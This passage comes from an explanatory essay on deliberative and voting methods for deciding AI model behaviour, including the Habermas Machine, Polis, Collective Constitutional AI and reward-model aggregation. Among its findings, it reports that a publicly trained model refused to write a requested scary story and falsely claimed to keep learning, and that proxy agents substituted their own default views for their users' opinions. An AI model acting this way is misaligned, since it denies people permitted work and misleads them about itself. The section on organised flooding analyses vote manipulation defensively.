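Tessler and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups on five questions, but didn't change on Brexit. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, for an easier asylum policy from 39 to 51 percent, and for encouraging national pride from 42 to 57 percent.

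These shifts may have occurred because separate groups found the same arguments persuasive, or because the single mediator they shared biased all of them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that received more statements on the "agree" side moved further towards agreeing, and found no significant relationship. This is some reassurance, but a test of this size could miss a modest bias, and it would not detect slanted framing that left a statement's overall position unchanged.

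The sessions also had no expert testimony or fact-finding, and the machine does not check facts. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that assisted dying is illegal in their country, they may all endorse a statement that repeats the mistake. Deliberative polls use briefing papers and expert panels to prevent this, and organisers could add both before the drafting stage.

### What happens to minority views

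To measure whose opinions shaped a statement, Tessler and colleagues used software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then placed every opinion and statement on a line running from "disagree" to "agree". If the minority's average opinion is at 0 and the majority's at 1, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

The first statements gave minorities an average weight of 0.29, exactly proportional to their average share of the group, 29 percent. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues explain that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts objections from the minority, and the revision incorporates them. Members' own opinions, however, tended to shift toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

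The measure is rough, since a person's place on the line accounted for only 41 percent of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. It also can't show whether a particular objection survived in the statement. In the speed-limit example, the sentence about fuel and pollution might bring the statement closer to the person who wanted lower limits, even though that sentence doesn't call for them.

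Evidence from larger collections of opinions is less encouraging. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising public opinions, 3,000 in all, and found that they tended to under-represent minority stances. To assess so many summaries, the study used another model trained to predict people's judgements, so its result depends partly on how accurate those predictions are. Minority viewpoints are often under-represented in training text too, which Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point to in *Position* as a possible cause.

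The Habermas Machine may have done better because its groups were small, because its training used group members' own ratings, or because members could object to a draft. The last of these is probably the easiest to copy. An organiser who summarises a thousand comments can send the draft to the commenters and ask what it leaves out. But this may produce several hundred critiques, and summarising those can lose minority views again.

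For large groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the text at every layer, which is harder when a model summarizes a thousand opinions at once and might invent some. The risk is that every table drops the same minority view. If one person in ten holds a view and the seating spreads those people evenly, each table has one of them. If every table's statement omits the view, later layers would have no trace of something a hundred people believe. Passing a list of objections upwards with each statement, along with the number of people who made them, would prevent this.

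### Whether this counts as deliberation

Participants in these experiments never speak to one another. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that finding consensus without human interaction cannot reasonably count as deliberation. He thinks people learn what others value, and come to respect them, through friction with each other. The 2024 experiments measured agreement and endorsement but, he points out, not whether participants' attitudes to each other changed.

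Tessler and colleagues concede much of this in their 2026 paper. They accept that private mediation does little to build trust, empathy or reciprocity, and say nobody yet knows whether a lasting agreement needs them. Writing privately does reduce the pressure to conform that helped push Boulder's liberals further left. In surveys after the 2024 sessions, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure. These are impressions of a single session, so they only partly answer Sætra.

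How much his objection matters depends on what a developer wants from the procedure. If the developer wants to find out which rule on assisted dying people would accept, their rankings of carefully written alternatives are useful evidence even if they never meet. But if the aim is to give the rule authority, those who lose may reasonably want to have put their case to the people who outvoted them. An organiser can let people talk first and use the machine's drafts afterwards. Tessler and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a human facilitator edits the drafts before the group sees them.

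Another objection concerns the name "Habermas Machine". Tessler and colleagues wrote that Habermas expected agreement to emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), replies that this misreads him. On his account, Habermas asks participants to be open to agreement but does not require them to reach it, even calls consensus "unattainable", and holds that any result must remain open to challenge. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine, by contrast, fails by its own standard if a discussion ends without agreement.

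The 2026 paper responds to such criticism by explaining that common ground can include propositions people accept for the sake of a discussion without believing them, and that a statement can record the group's disagreements. This answers the complaint about what the machine can write, but training still rewarded endorsement, and the voting rule still returns a winner even if every draft is unpopular. An organiser would need to set a minimum level of support, such as endorsement by most members of each main group, and report "no agreement" whenever the winning statement falls short.

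Palomo Hernández calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, which describes the averaging rule of 2022 better than the rankings that replaced it. He also objects that a model generated the questions and the designers removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments, so the designers decided what people could debate. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but he acknowledges that groups could use the tool on their own questions.

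Opacity is harder to deal with. Anyone can recount the votes in a Schulze election, but here predicted votes eliminate most of the drafts, and a member can't see why the model predicted that she would dislike a draft she never saw. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this can undermine the legitimacy of the result. They suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings, and asking them questions where the model's predictions are uncertain. They also warn that the predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English. Members rank some of the drafts themselves, so organisers could easily check this by comparing predicted with actual rankings, and could publish the error for each group of participants.

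The experiments also had no political stakes. Someone who knows that a company will adopt the winning statement might exaggerate her opinion to bring the draft closer to her view. Tessler and colleagues say that the machine relies on participants being sincere and that researchers need to study how people might manipulate it.

### Replacing the participants

The Habermas Machine speeds up the mediator's work, but its participants still need about an hour for three questions. At that rate, one group would need about 330 hours for the 986 prompts in CoVal, OpenAI's collection of contested questions, and a chatbot's users raise many more questions than that.

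In 2023 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed a way around the shortage of human time. Organisers would record real deliberations on questions of value, train a language model on the recordings, and have it simulate deliberations on questions that no panel had discussed. Developers could run the simulation on thousands of questions and use its conclusions in training, while real panels supplied new recordings as opinions changed. Leike presented the idea as a step towards Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

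The proposal depends on the model having learned how people's discussions lead to their conclusions. It might instead have learned to restate common opinions from its training data in the style of a panel. Reading the transcripts won't show which it learned, because they would look convincing either way. A better test would keep some questions out of training, put them to real panels and compare their conclusions with the model's. It should also put the same question to two real panels, because they won't always agree, and a simulation shouldn't be expected to match a panel more closely than a second panel does.

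Even a simulation that passed would lose the safeguard of real members who can object. Models would draft, debate and approve the statement, so a mistake they share could go uncorrected at every stage.

### Representatives that people can correct

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that tries to keep people involved while AI agents take part in discussions for them. An agent interviews a user and records what it learns in a memory file. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through open discussions and joins those for which it judges that the file contains enough information. It posts an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method then selects the winning statement. The user can edit the memory file or anything the agent has posted, and the site immediately recalculates the result.

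By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had posted 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Low and colleagues first measured how much the opinions differed, using a similarity score on which 1 means two texts have the same measured meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after the agent interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

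Giving an agent more information about its user didn't seem to help, because agents with longer memory files produced opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike. Agents that users ran on other systems were just as similar to one another as the site's own. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own tendencies on a topic were replacing what the agents knew about their users. However, the comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with.

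Users could correct these errors, but of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and many probably never looked. When a user corrects her memory file, the change affects only what the agent posts from then on. She has to find and fix older opinions herself, and there are more of them if her agent has posted often.

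Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a final statement, using discussions from the site. They conclude that representative statements tend to be vague, while statements specific enough to act on lose the agents' support. This trade-off would matter to a developer because a grader can do little with a vague rule, but the evidence for it is shaky. Two language models judged which statements best fitted each agent's opinion, and they disagreed sharply about a method that asked a single model to be specific. One judge favoured the specific statement over a plain summary in 26 percent of clear verdicts, and the other did so in 87 percent. By the second judge's verdicts, being specific lost very little support. The test covered ten discussions, and no users judged the statements.

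None of these figures measures how accurately an agent represents its user, since varied opinions can all be wrong and similar ones can be right if the users agree. Low and colleagues describe a stricter standard that Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025, under which an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with that person taking part. Jarrett and colleagues showed that developers can train models towards this standard, but the standard can miss mistakes. If four members of a group favour full answers on assisted dying, an agent can misstate the fifth member's objection without changing the result. The objection would then be missing from any record of dissent.

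A direct check would compare the agent's opinion with one the user wrote before seeing it. She should write her opinion again a few weeks later to show how consistent she is, since the agent can't be expected to match her more closely than her own two answers match. Organisers should report the results separately for people with unusual views, because models that predict individual raters' judgements are already less accurate for them, and a model's default answer is most likely to replace their opinions.

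Enríquez and colleagues think AI should not take this role at all. They argue that people change their minds, gain empathy and justify themselves to others only by taking part, so AI should help citizens deliberate and leave the judgements to them. Low and colleagues share some of this concern. Most of the exchange on their site happens while the user is away, and they can't tell whether it ever changes the user's mind.

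A developer could make more limited use of simulated panels, to help choose which questions to put to a real panel. If different models, or simulations of different populations, reach conflicting conclusions about a rule, the developer has a good reason to ask people. Agreement among the simulations would be weaker evidence, because Habermolt's agents turned out to be so alike, so the developer should also ask people a random sample of the questions the simulations agreed on.

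## Voting on short statements and training a model on the result

The Habermas Machine suits small groups better than large ones because each participant has to write an opinion, rank drafts and criticise the winning draft. In a less demanding method, participants write single-sentence statements, such as "The chatbot should explain what the law says about assisted dying", and vote on one another's. The organiser keeps the statements that people on different sides accept. In 2023 Anthropic used this method to write a constitution and trained a model on it.

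### How Polis finds agreement

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known tool of this kind, a free web application. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone else's. This prevents quarrels and gives the software a simple table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as 1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0.

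Most of the table is empty, because few people vote on everything. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. It then places people on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions along which their votes differ most. People who vote alike end up near one another, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into two to five groups. None of these steps uses the wording of the statements.

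Finally, the software scores each statement by multiplying together the shares of each cluster that agree with it:

C(s) = P(agree | cluster 1) × P(agree | cluster 2) × … × P(agree | cluster k)

Small and colleagues call this group-aware consensus, while Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, calls it group-informed consensus. Suppose 100 people form one cluster of 80 and another of 20:

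| Statement | Cluster of 80 | Cluster of 20 | Overall agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer an adult's questions about assisted dying fully | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.27 |
| Explain the law and suggest talking to a doctor | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

A simple vote would rank the first statement higher, but multiplying the clusters' agreement rates ranks the second higher. The sizes of the clusters don't enter the formula, so the 20 people have as much influence as the 80. If only 30 percent of the smaller cluster agree, the score can't exceed 0.30, even if everyone in the larger cluster agrees. The score also falls as the number of clusters rises. A statement with 70 percent support in each of three clusters scores 0.34, so organisers should not compare scores from consultations with different numbers of clusters.

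Polis had its first large test in national policy in 2015, when Taiwan used it to consult people on how to regulate Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderation and the removal of people who had cast few votes left 98 statements and 1,238 participants. The participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both groups wanted liability insurance for drivers. Agreement also depended on wording. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they accepted that taxi services could improve. An official writing a fixed questionnaire might easily have asked only about manners and recorded a disagreement.

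### What the clusters can hide

The score protects a minority only if the software puts it in its own cluster. Suppose 12 people out of 100 reject a statement and the other 88 accept it. If the 12 form their own cluster, the product is zero. If they are spread evenly over two clusters of 50, agreement is 88 percent in each and the product is 0.77. The votes on this statement are the same in both cases, and the clusters differ because people voted differently on the other statements.

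The two-dimensional map makes this more likely. In the Uber consultation, the first dimension accounted for 22 percent of the variation in votes and the second for 6.2 percent, so the map left out about 72 percent. A minority that differed from its neighbours only in the omitted variation would probably not have received its own cluster.

Another problem is that a statement with few votes can score higher than one with many. Small and colleagues estimate the share of a cluster that agrees as (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes), so that a single vote isn't treated as certainty and a statement with no votes starts at one half. If five people in each of two clusters vote on a statement and all agree, the estimate is 6/7 per cluster and the product is 0.73, based on ten votes. If 100 people in each cluster vote on a statement and 84 agree, the product is only 0.69, based on 200 votes.

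Early voters also influence which statements later participants see. Polis shows new statements more often, but it also favours those that people have agreed with so far. Other things being equal, a statement with 20 percent agreement is one-sixteenth as likely to come up next as one with 80 percent. Small and colleagues acknowledge that statements submitted early collect more votes. An organiser can check for these problems by repeating the clustering on random halves of the participants to see which statements stay near the top, and by publishing the number of votes behind each score.

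### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic ran its 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes each step, including the many that required the researchers' own judgement.

Huang and colleagues consulted only adults in the United States, partly because several of the researchers lived there and knew the country. A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region, though its tools did not allow matching by race. People could take part only if they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam. The researchers thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT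 by March 2023. But the other 42 percent had not, and the filter required more than having heard of it.

Pilot participants had also been confused about what to write, so the researchers supplied 21 seed statements as examples, seven of them adapted from the constitution that Anthropic already used for its Claude models. At least nine of the seeds reappear in the finished constitution, either alone or merged with participants' statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's document. Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because participants eventually had 275 statements to vote on, but this reuse makes their view doubtful. Participants might have proposed the same ideas without help, but the overlap between the public's constitution and Anthropic's is still weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if participants had seen no examples.

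Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant. The moderators reworded some statements instead of deleting them. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything, so nobody learned whether other participants wanted an AI to inform on its users.

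The participants cast 38,252 votes, so the average person voted on at most about one in seven statements. The software found two clusters, whose published sizes (708 and 386) add up to 92 more people than the reported sample. Agreement was generally high, with a median score of 0.70 and a range from 0.04 to 0.96.

### From votes to principles

No formula determines what score is high enough. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, so that a difference in length would not disrupt training. The resulting cut-off of 0.723 was fairly demanding, since a product of two shares can reach 0.723 only if each share is at least that high. But if Anthropic's constitution had contained 150 ideas, the public's constitution would have included rules with less support.

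The statements that failed included "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister", which few people supported. Two others divided the clusters. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as seed statements.

The smaller cluster could defeat a statement that most people supported, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants choose govern the model. But majority rule does fairly describe what happened to anyone whose objections the clusters did not reflect.

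Three researchers then merged similar statements, working separately and settling their differences by discussion. For example, they combined statements about encouraging the common good, inspiring peaceful dialogue and helping communities to flourish. Nobody had voted on the combined statement, though each part had won votes. The researchers also chose not to give extra weight to ideas that many people had submitted or that had scored higher than the others.

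The last change was grammatical, but it also changed the meaning of the rules. Constitutional AI needs a principle that a grader model can use to choose between two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The participant had described a standard that an answer could meet, but the new version rewards more respect without limit.

One of the resulting principles was "Choose the response that is least scary". When someone asked the model trained on these principles for a very scary story about death, it declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. A person who votes for an AI that isn't scary probably doesn't object to it writing ghost stories on request. The vote may have accurately recorded what people wanted, but turning it into a training objective still lost part of it.

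### Comparing the two models

Anthropic trained a Public model on the new constitution, which had 75 principles, and a Standard model on its existing one, which had 58. Everything else was the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness, the training prompts and the random seeds. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports these scores:

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of knowledge and language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
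| GSM8K, a test of school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Elo ratings come from people who talked with two models at once and chose the answer they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Huang and colleagues summarise the models as equivalent, which is reasonable for the first three measures, but raters slightly preferred the Standard model on harmlessness. The 22-point gap corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons and was only just statistically significant.

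The clearest improvement was on BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. The Public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The public's constitution, unlike Anthropic's, contains a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities.

It is less clear that public participation caused the improvement. The Public constitution emphasizes impartiality more, and a model that avoids taking sides will probably do well on a test that rewards it for not guessing. A few employees could have written an equally impartial document. Training a third model on such a document would help separate the effect of the wording from the effect of asking the public. Training each model several times with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary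 by chance.

OpinionQA compares a model's answers with those Americans give in surveys. On this test, the two models did not differ measurably in which ideologies they favoured, but the Public model resembled every political group less, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. A constitution based on Americans' votes therefore produced answers less like Americans' own. This need not be a failure, since someone can hold strong opinions and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

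Two of the researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model declined to take a view. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied that it was "designed to continuously learn and improve" and became smarter as it was exposed to more data. The Standard model correctly said that its knowledge was fixed. Huang and colleagues connect the Public model's answer to a principle that favours responses showing "learning from mistakes and improvement". If they are right, training on that principle rewarded a false claim, even though the constitution contains repeated requests for honesty.

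These examples are suggestive, but the researchers chose the prompts and had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution. They also used the same training prompts for both models, which may have given some of the public's principles little chance to affect the model. The sample was entirely American, and Huang and colleagues do not claim that it expressed the will of even the American public.

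The experiment is now three years old. In its launch post, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) hoped that communities around the world would train models suited to their own needs. Much of the research since then has studied single steps of the process. *C3AI* (2025), which studies how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated how far a model follows any specific principle. It also cites evidence that a few general principles can make an assistant fairly harmless, while specific ones are better at steering its detailed behaviour. OpenAI's CoVal collected criteria for particular answers from people in 19 countries, which avoided some of the vagueness of general rules and the limits of an American sample.

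### Bland winners

Vague statements can win support in every cluster most easily. Under one principle in the Public constitution, the grader chooses the response that "has the most good qualities". Under others, it chooses the most "worthwhile" or the most "acceptable" one. People on both sides of the assisted dying debate could vote for all of these principles.

Huang and colleagues read the high scores as a sign of common ground that could cross party lines. Some of that common ground is surely real, since people also agreed on specific rules, such as asking the user to clarify an unclear question. But the average score across 275 statements depends on how many of them were vague. If participants had submitted more statements about abortion and fewer about kindness, the same people would have looked more divided.

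Janet Connor, an anthropologist at Leiden University, makes a broader criticism in *Computing consensus* (2026). She argues that Polis treats consensus as a pattern that already exists in people's votes, whereas people normally reach it by talking. She warns of "illusions of consensus", especially now that the platform's developers have experimented with having Claude write statements that everyone is likely to accept. Her main example is a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and gave it up. Its leader said the winning statements had no substantive connection, so he didn't think the word "consensus" applied. Connor found no other public complaint of this kind, and her study relies mostly on the developers' talks and papers, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

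Her distinction is still useful. Voting on short statements is closer to answering a poll than to deliberating, even if other participants wrote the statements. Huang and colleagues themselves suggest adding discussion between participants, and examples of model behaviour that show what abstract principles lead to in practice.

### When majorities contradict themselves

The Dutch leader's complaint points to a deeper difficulty with Polis, which treats statements as logically independent. The rules in a constitution are logically related, and people who each hold consistent views can collectively vote for an inconsistent set of rules. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

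Suppose three people are deciding whether a model should stay neutral when a user asks if assisted dying should be legal. Ana thinks the question is contested and that models should stay neutral on contested questions. Ben agrees that it is contested but thinks a model should give its best judgement anyway. Cara wants neutrality on contested questions but thinks this one is settled.

| | This question is contested | Stay neutral on contested questions | Stay neutral here |
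|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majorities accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, even though nobody has made a mistake. If the developer puts the two premises into its constitution, a grader that applies them will reward neutrality, which two of the three people voted against. If the developer also adds the third result, the constitution will contradict itself.

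The developer could let people vote only on general premises and work out the consequences itself. This gives the model reasons it can apply to new questions, but sometimes leads to answers most people reject. Or the developer could let people vote only on conclusions. Ana, Ben and Cara would then get the behaviour most of them want here, but Ben and Cara want it for incompatible reasons, so the developer can't infer from their vote how the model should answer the next question.

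Requiring larger majorities helps when there are only a few premises. If 85 percent of people accept each of two premises, at most 30 percent can reject either, so at least 70 percent accept both. But with seven premises at the same level of support, the objectors could together include everybody, in which case no one would accept all seven. Objectors usually overlap more than this, but the Public constitution has 75 principles, and we can't tell from votes on single statements how many people would endorse the whole constitution.

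Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the model to handle conflicts between them. They say that handling these conflicts will need "much more human input and care" in practice. A sensible precaution before training is to work out what the draft constitution implies for a few dozen difficult questions and ask participants to vote on those implications. If they reject one, they can decide which principle to amend.

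### Common ground among unlimited statements

Polis ranks only the statements people submit. A language model could write millions of others, so the winner might be the best of a poor selection. Several recent papers try to define common ground among all the statements a model might produce.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, do this with vetoes. Any coalition can block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives, and a smaller coalition needs a larger share. Formally, a coalition T among n people blocks statement a if everyone in T prefers every statement in some set S to a, and

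μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

Here μ(S) is the probability that the model produces a statement from S when asked for one, and ε is a margin of error. If ε is zero, 30 percent of people can block a statement when they all prefer more than 70 percent of the alternatives to it. The statements that no coalition can block form what Chooi and colleagues call the ε-proportional veto core, after a concept Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

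They illustrate the difference from ordinary voting with a model that writes a neutral summary 99 times out of 100 and otherwise insults a minority. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, would choose the insult if a slight majority preferred it and regarded the neutral summaries as interchangeable. Under the veto definition, any group larger than 1 percent of the population can block the insult if its members prefer all the neutral summaries. Software doesn't have to identify the group as a cluster in advance, which removes a weakness of Polis.

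Finding such a statement is simple in principle. The organiser draws many statements from the model, picks a person at random and deletes the statement she likes least, then repeats this with other random people until one statement is left. Chooi and colleagues prove that with enough draws the last statement is very likely to be in the core. The number of draws, and therefore of questions, depends on the margin of error and the certainty required but not on the size of the population.

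However, for a margin of 0.1 and 95 percent certainty, the guarantee requires about 10,800 statements, and the first person would have to pick her least favourite from all of them. If people only compared two statements at a time, the procedure would take about 58 million comparisons. The guarantee covers the worst case, and much smaller samples worked well in the researchers' simulations.

In those simulations, GPT-5-mini played 100 voters with invented biographies. It wrote one statement for each voter and ranked all 100 statements from each voter's point of view. Each voting rule used only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers calculated the smallest ε at which nobody could block the winner, so lower scores are better. On abortion, the average ε was 0.0008 for a veto-based rule, 0.0075 for the Borda count and 0.0108 for the Schulze method. Plurality voting, which counts only first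 choices, scored 0.0865, worse than picking a statement at random (0.0609).

A rule designed to find the veto core naturally does best on a measure of closeness to it. The Schulze method's winners missed the core by only about one percentage point, a difference real participants might not notice. Chooi and colleagues found that the rules ranked in the same order on existing preference datasets, but no participants judged whether the winning statements felt like common ground.

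In another simulation, the researchers asked a GPT model to write a common-ground statement on abortion for a population made up entirely of conservatives. Given only the topic, the model scored 0.2775, worse than the 0.1751 for a random statement (lower is better). Adding the voters' biographies improved its score to 0.1065. A model's default middle ground can therefore be a poor guide to a population unlike the one it implicitly reflects.

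The definition also depends on which statements the model tends to write. Suppose a fifth of the population opposes full answers about assisted dying. If 85 percent of the model's drafts recommend something else, and the opponents prefer all of these, they can block a draft recommending full answers. If only 15 percent of the drafts recommend something else, the opponents lose that veto, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Chooi and colleagues say that the distribution of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters, so organisers also have to get agreement on it before they start.

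*Probably Approximately Consensus* (Blair, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) looks for a range of acceptable opinions instead of a single statement. It arranges opinions along one line, for example from rapid AI development to strict precaution, and assumes that each person approves of one unbroken stretch of it. An opinion's score is the number of people who approve of it minus the number who don't. The consensus is the stretch with the highest total score, where opinions that come up more often count for more. If ten people vote on five neighbouring opinions and the approvals are 3, 6, 8, 7 and 2, the scores are −4, 2, 6, 4 and −6, and the best stretch is the middle three.

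The weighting is meant to keep bland statements from winning. Blair and colleagues give the example of a statement that most progress in AI has come from universities. Everyone might approve of it because nobody cares much about it. Opinions on whether companies should publish their models come up more often in debate, so they would count for more. Blair and colleagues prove that a large enough random sample of opinions will, with high probability, yield a stretch that scores nearly as well as the best possible one. However, the experiments used only artificial voters, and the assumption of one unbroken stretch may be wrong for real voters. For example, someone might accept either a full answer about assisted dying or a plain refusal, but object to a vague reply in between.

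Fish and colleagues developed generative social choice, a framework that does not require one statement to suit everybody. As Chooi and colleagues explain, it uses a language model to find several statements that together represent the population, so it can guarantee minorities representation even if no statement is common ground. On assisted dying, one statement might favor full answers, another legal information only, and a third refusal. This would be a good way to report a disagreement or offer users a choice of settings, but a developer that needs a single default would still have to choose between the statements.

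### Organised flooding

Anyone with a link can join an open consultation, including people with a stake in the result and bots posing as people. Anthropic's experiment largely avoided this risk by recruiting participants through a survey company. The Uber consultation was more exposed to it because the organisers invited interest groups and advertised on Facebook.

Multiplying agreement across clusters makes some attacks harder. A thousand fake supporters who form their own cluster can't raise agreement with a statement in the other clusters. But it also lets a small group block a statement, because the formula ignores cluster size. In the earlier example, if 20 fake accounts form a third cluster and all reject the statement about explaining the law, Polis estimates their agreement at 1/22, and the statement's score falls from 0.49 to 0.02.

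A patient attacker can also raise a statement's score by joining the cluster that opposes it. Only 6 of the 20 people in the smaller cluster supported the statement in favour of full answers. If 80 fake accounts copy that cluster's votes on everything else, the software will group them with it. If they then vote for full answers, agreement in the cluster rises from 30 to 86 percent, and the product rises from 0.27 to 0.77. The two sides appear to have reconciled, although no real person has changed their mind.

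Flooding a consultation with statements uses up participants' time and leaves fewer votes for each genuine statement. It would also distort the newer definitions of common ground if organisers used participants' statements to decide which opinions are frequent. Anthropic required each person to cast 30 votes before submitting their first statement, which discourages careless people but hardly slows an automated program.

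The strongest defence is to control who votes. An organiser can accept statements from anyone but let only a randomly recruited panel score them, which keeps the public's ideas without counting fake supporters. If open voting matters for other reasons, the organiser can publish the panel's and the open site's results separately. A large gap between them could mean that the panel missed a group with strong views or that someone organised a campaign. To tell which, the organiser would need to check when the accounts joined and how closely their votes match.

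## Combining conflicting comparisons into one reward

Participants in a Polis consultation can look up the formula that ranks the statements. RLHF also turns conflicting judgements into a single result, but nobody counts votes in the process. The reward model gives each answer only one score, so training has to settle people's disagreements. The method it uses follows from the loss function and amounts to the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule.

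### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose. It gives every answer y a reward r(y), and assumes that someone who compares y with z chooses y with probability

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

An answer's chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 percent.

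Developers fit the rewards by minimising a loss. Each comparison in which someone chose y over z adds −log σ(r(y) − r(z)) to the loss. This adds 0.05 if the model scores y 3 points higher than z, and 3.05 if it scores y 3 points lower.

The formula doesn't depend on who made each choice, so a 55–45 split among 100 people who are all certain produces the same loss as one hesitant person who answers 100 times and picks y 55 times. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes this as treating conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. That is reasonable when people are judging whether a summary is accurate, but much less so when they are judging how a model should talk about assisted dying.

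### The voting rule inside the loss

The Borda score of an answer is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. (This is the usual points system, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.) Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model ranks answers in the order of their Borda scores if it is trained on unlimited comparisons, every pair comes up equally often, and the model can give each answer any score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the key equation in the proof to score tournaments in 1929.

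The proof is short. Write p(y, z) for the share of people who prefer y to z. With unlimited data, the loss is proportional to

L = −Σ p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers. Changing r(y) affects only the comparisons that involve y, and the slope of the loss is

dL/dr(y) = Σ [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)]

where the sum now covers every other answer z. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the two parts must have the same total:

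Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y, z)

The right-hand side is y's Borda score multiplied by the number of other answers. The model may therefore mispredict individual pairs, but it has to get each answer's average win rate right.

We still have to show that a higher average means a higher reward. If we add ½ to both sides, as if y had tied with itself, the left-hand side becomes F(r(y)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z, including y. F is the same function for every answer and increases with t, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

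### One hundred people and three answers

Suppose a user asks a model whether assisted dying should be legal. The model could give its own view, set out both sides, or decline to answer. 100 people rank these options.

| People | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | View | Both sides | Decline |
| 40 | Decline | Both sides | View |
| 15 | Both sides | View | Decline |

If people could vote only for their favourite, "view" would win with 45 votes and "both sides" would come last. But 55 people prefer "both sides" to "view" and 60 prefer it to "decline", so its Borda score is (0.55 + 0.60)/2 = 0.575. "View" scores (0.45 + 0.60)/2 = 0.525, and "decline" scores 0.40. The reward model therefore ranks the compromise first.

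The best-fitting rewards put "both sides" about 0.135 ahead of "view" and 0.47 ahead of "decline". They predict that 53 percent of people prefer "both sides" to "view", compared with the true figure of 55, and they are also off by about two points on each of the other pairs. No rewards could match all three percentages, because the model scores all the answers on a single scale.

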